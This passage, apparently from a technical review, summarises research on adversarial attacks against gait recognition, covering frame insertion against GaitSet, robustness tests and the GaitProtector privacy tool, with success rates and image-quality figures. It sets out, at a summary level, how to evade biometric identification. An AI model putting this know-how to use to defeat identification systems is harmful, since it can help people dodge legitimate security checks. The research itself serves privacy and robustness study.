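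*Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why ordinary pixel noise suits gait recognition poorly. Noise added to the video doesn't carry over into the silhouettes as intended, because the system first separates the walker from the background. Noise added directly to the silhouettes leaves grey marks on images that should be pure black and white. The attack therefore leaves most frames untouched and either replaces a few with complete new silhouettes or inserts extra ones.

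An image generator produces the new silhouettes. The attack software searches for generator inputs that move the sequence's embedding away from the original, while a second network penalises images that don't look like real silhouettes. This penalty doesn't limit changes to individual pixels, which may be large. The attack limits how many frames it alters.

He et al. had full access to GaitSet, a matcher that treats a sequence as an unordered set of frames. They inserted frames into 30-frame sequences from CASIA-B, a standard gait dataset, so that GaitSet no longer identified the walker.

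| Inserted frames | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging success | 52.49% | 85.27% | 96.29% | 98.43% | 99.44% |

Adding frames one at a time until the attack worked took 1.6 frames on average. Impersonation was harder. For people walking normally, the system identified the chosen target in 15.1% of cases with one frame in 40 replaced, 37.6% with one in 20 and 65.6% with one in 10. In these tests, the system picks the closest match from a gallery, so no threshold or FAR applies.

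Replacing frames with real silhouettes of other people, or with randomly generated ones, lowered accuracy only slightly. The damage therefore came from the choice of silhouette, not from interrupting the sequence.

PSNR is a poor measure of this attack. Suppose one frame in 40 is replaced and 10% of its pixels flip. That frame has a PSNR of 10 dB, the whole sequence has 26 dB, and the average of the per-frame PSNRs is infinite because 39 frames are unchanged. An inserted frame has no original to compare it with. None of these numbers measures the sudden change of pose between neighbouring frames, a flaw that He and colleagues themselves point out.

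Replacing one frame in 40 reduced GaitGAN's accuracy only slightly, from 52.2% to 49.1%. GaitGAN averages all the silhouettes into one picture before matching, which limits the damage because one frame in 40 can change a pixel of the average by at most 6.4 brightness levels. But He and colleagues had designed the replacement frames to fool GaitSet, so poor transfer to GaitGAN may also explain the small drop. An attack aimed at GaitGAN would show how much protection averaging gives.

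The survey *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021) lists an earlier attack that also used generated gait images against GaitSet.

### Gait results since 2025

Ordinary faults in a few video frames harm gait matching much less than faults chosen by an attacker. *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar et al., 2025) tested six gait matchers on video with 15 kinds of corruption. Frozen or missing frames had little effect, because the remaining frames still showed how the person walked. GaitSet was among the most stable matchers, yet two or three frames chosen by an attacker usually defeat it, so a matcher's stability under random faults is not evidence that it will withstand an attack.

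Blur, digital noise and objects blocking the view harmed recognition most. Sayera and colleagues added the noise to the colour video before software extracted the silhouettes. Noise in the video can thus disturb recognition, even if its effect on the silhouette is hard to control.

*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy tool that changes every frame by altering the walker's shape instead of adding faint noise. It uses a video diffusion model to redraw a sequence of 30 silhouettes so that they match the walker's identity less and a chosen target's more. A final step pushes each pixel towards black or white.

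Duan and colleagues tested 120 pairs from CASIA-B on three matchers that the attack had not used. They compared their full method with a version of PGD that edits only the outline, and with an untargeted version of their method.

| Method | Target identified | Walker still identified | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the outline | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14.86 dB | 0.810 | 0.137 |
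| No target | 0% | 7.8% | 17.13 dB | 0.735 | 0.134 |
| Full method | 47.5% | 20.0% | 19.46 dB | 0.805 | 0.088 |

The matchers identified 87.2% of the unaltered walkers. The full method is best at impersonation and has the best PSNR and LPIPS, but outline PGD is better at hiding the walker. The two methods have almost equal SSIMs, although outline PGD produces jagged bodies. In a purely black-and-white image, a PSNR of 19.46 dB would mean that about 1.1% of the pixels had flipped, and 14.86 dB would mean about 3.3%.

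These results come from a strict test in which the system first converts every pixel to pure black or white. This erases any grey mark too faint to cross the midpoint between the two, however many pixels it covers. About 2.8% of the pixels in the two collections of real silhouettes that Duan and colleagues used are grey, and most matchers accept grey pixels. An attack that relies on faint grey noise can therefore succeed in a benchmark but fail once a system adds this step. The step lowered the full method's impersonation success only from 52.5% to 47.5%, so most of the method's effect came from changes to the body's shape.
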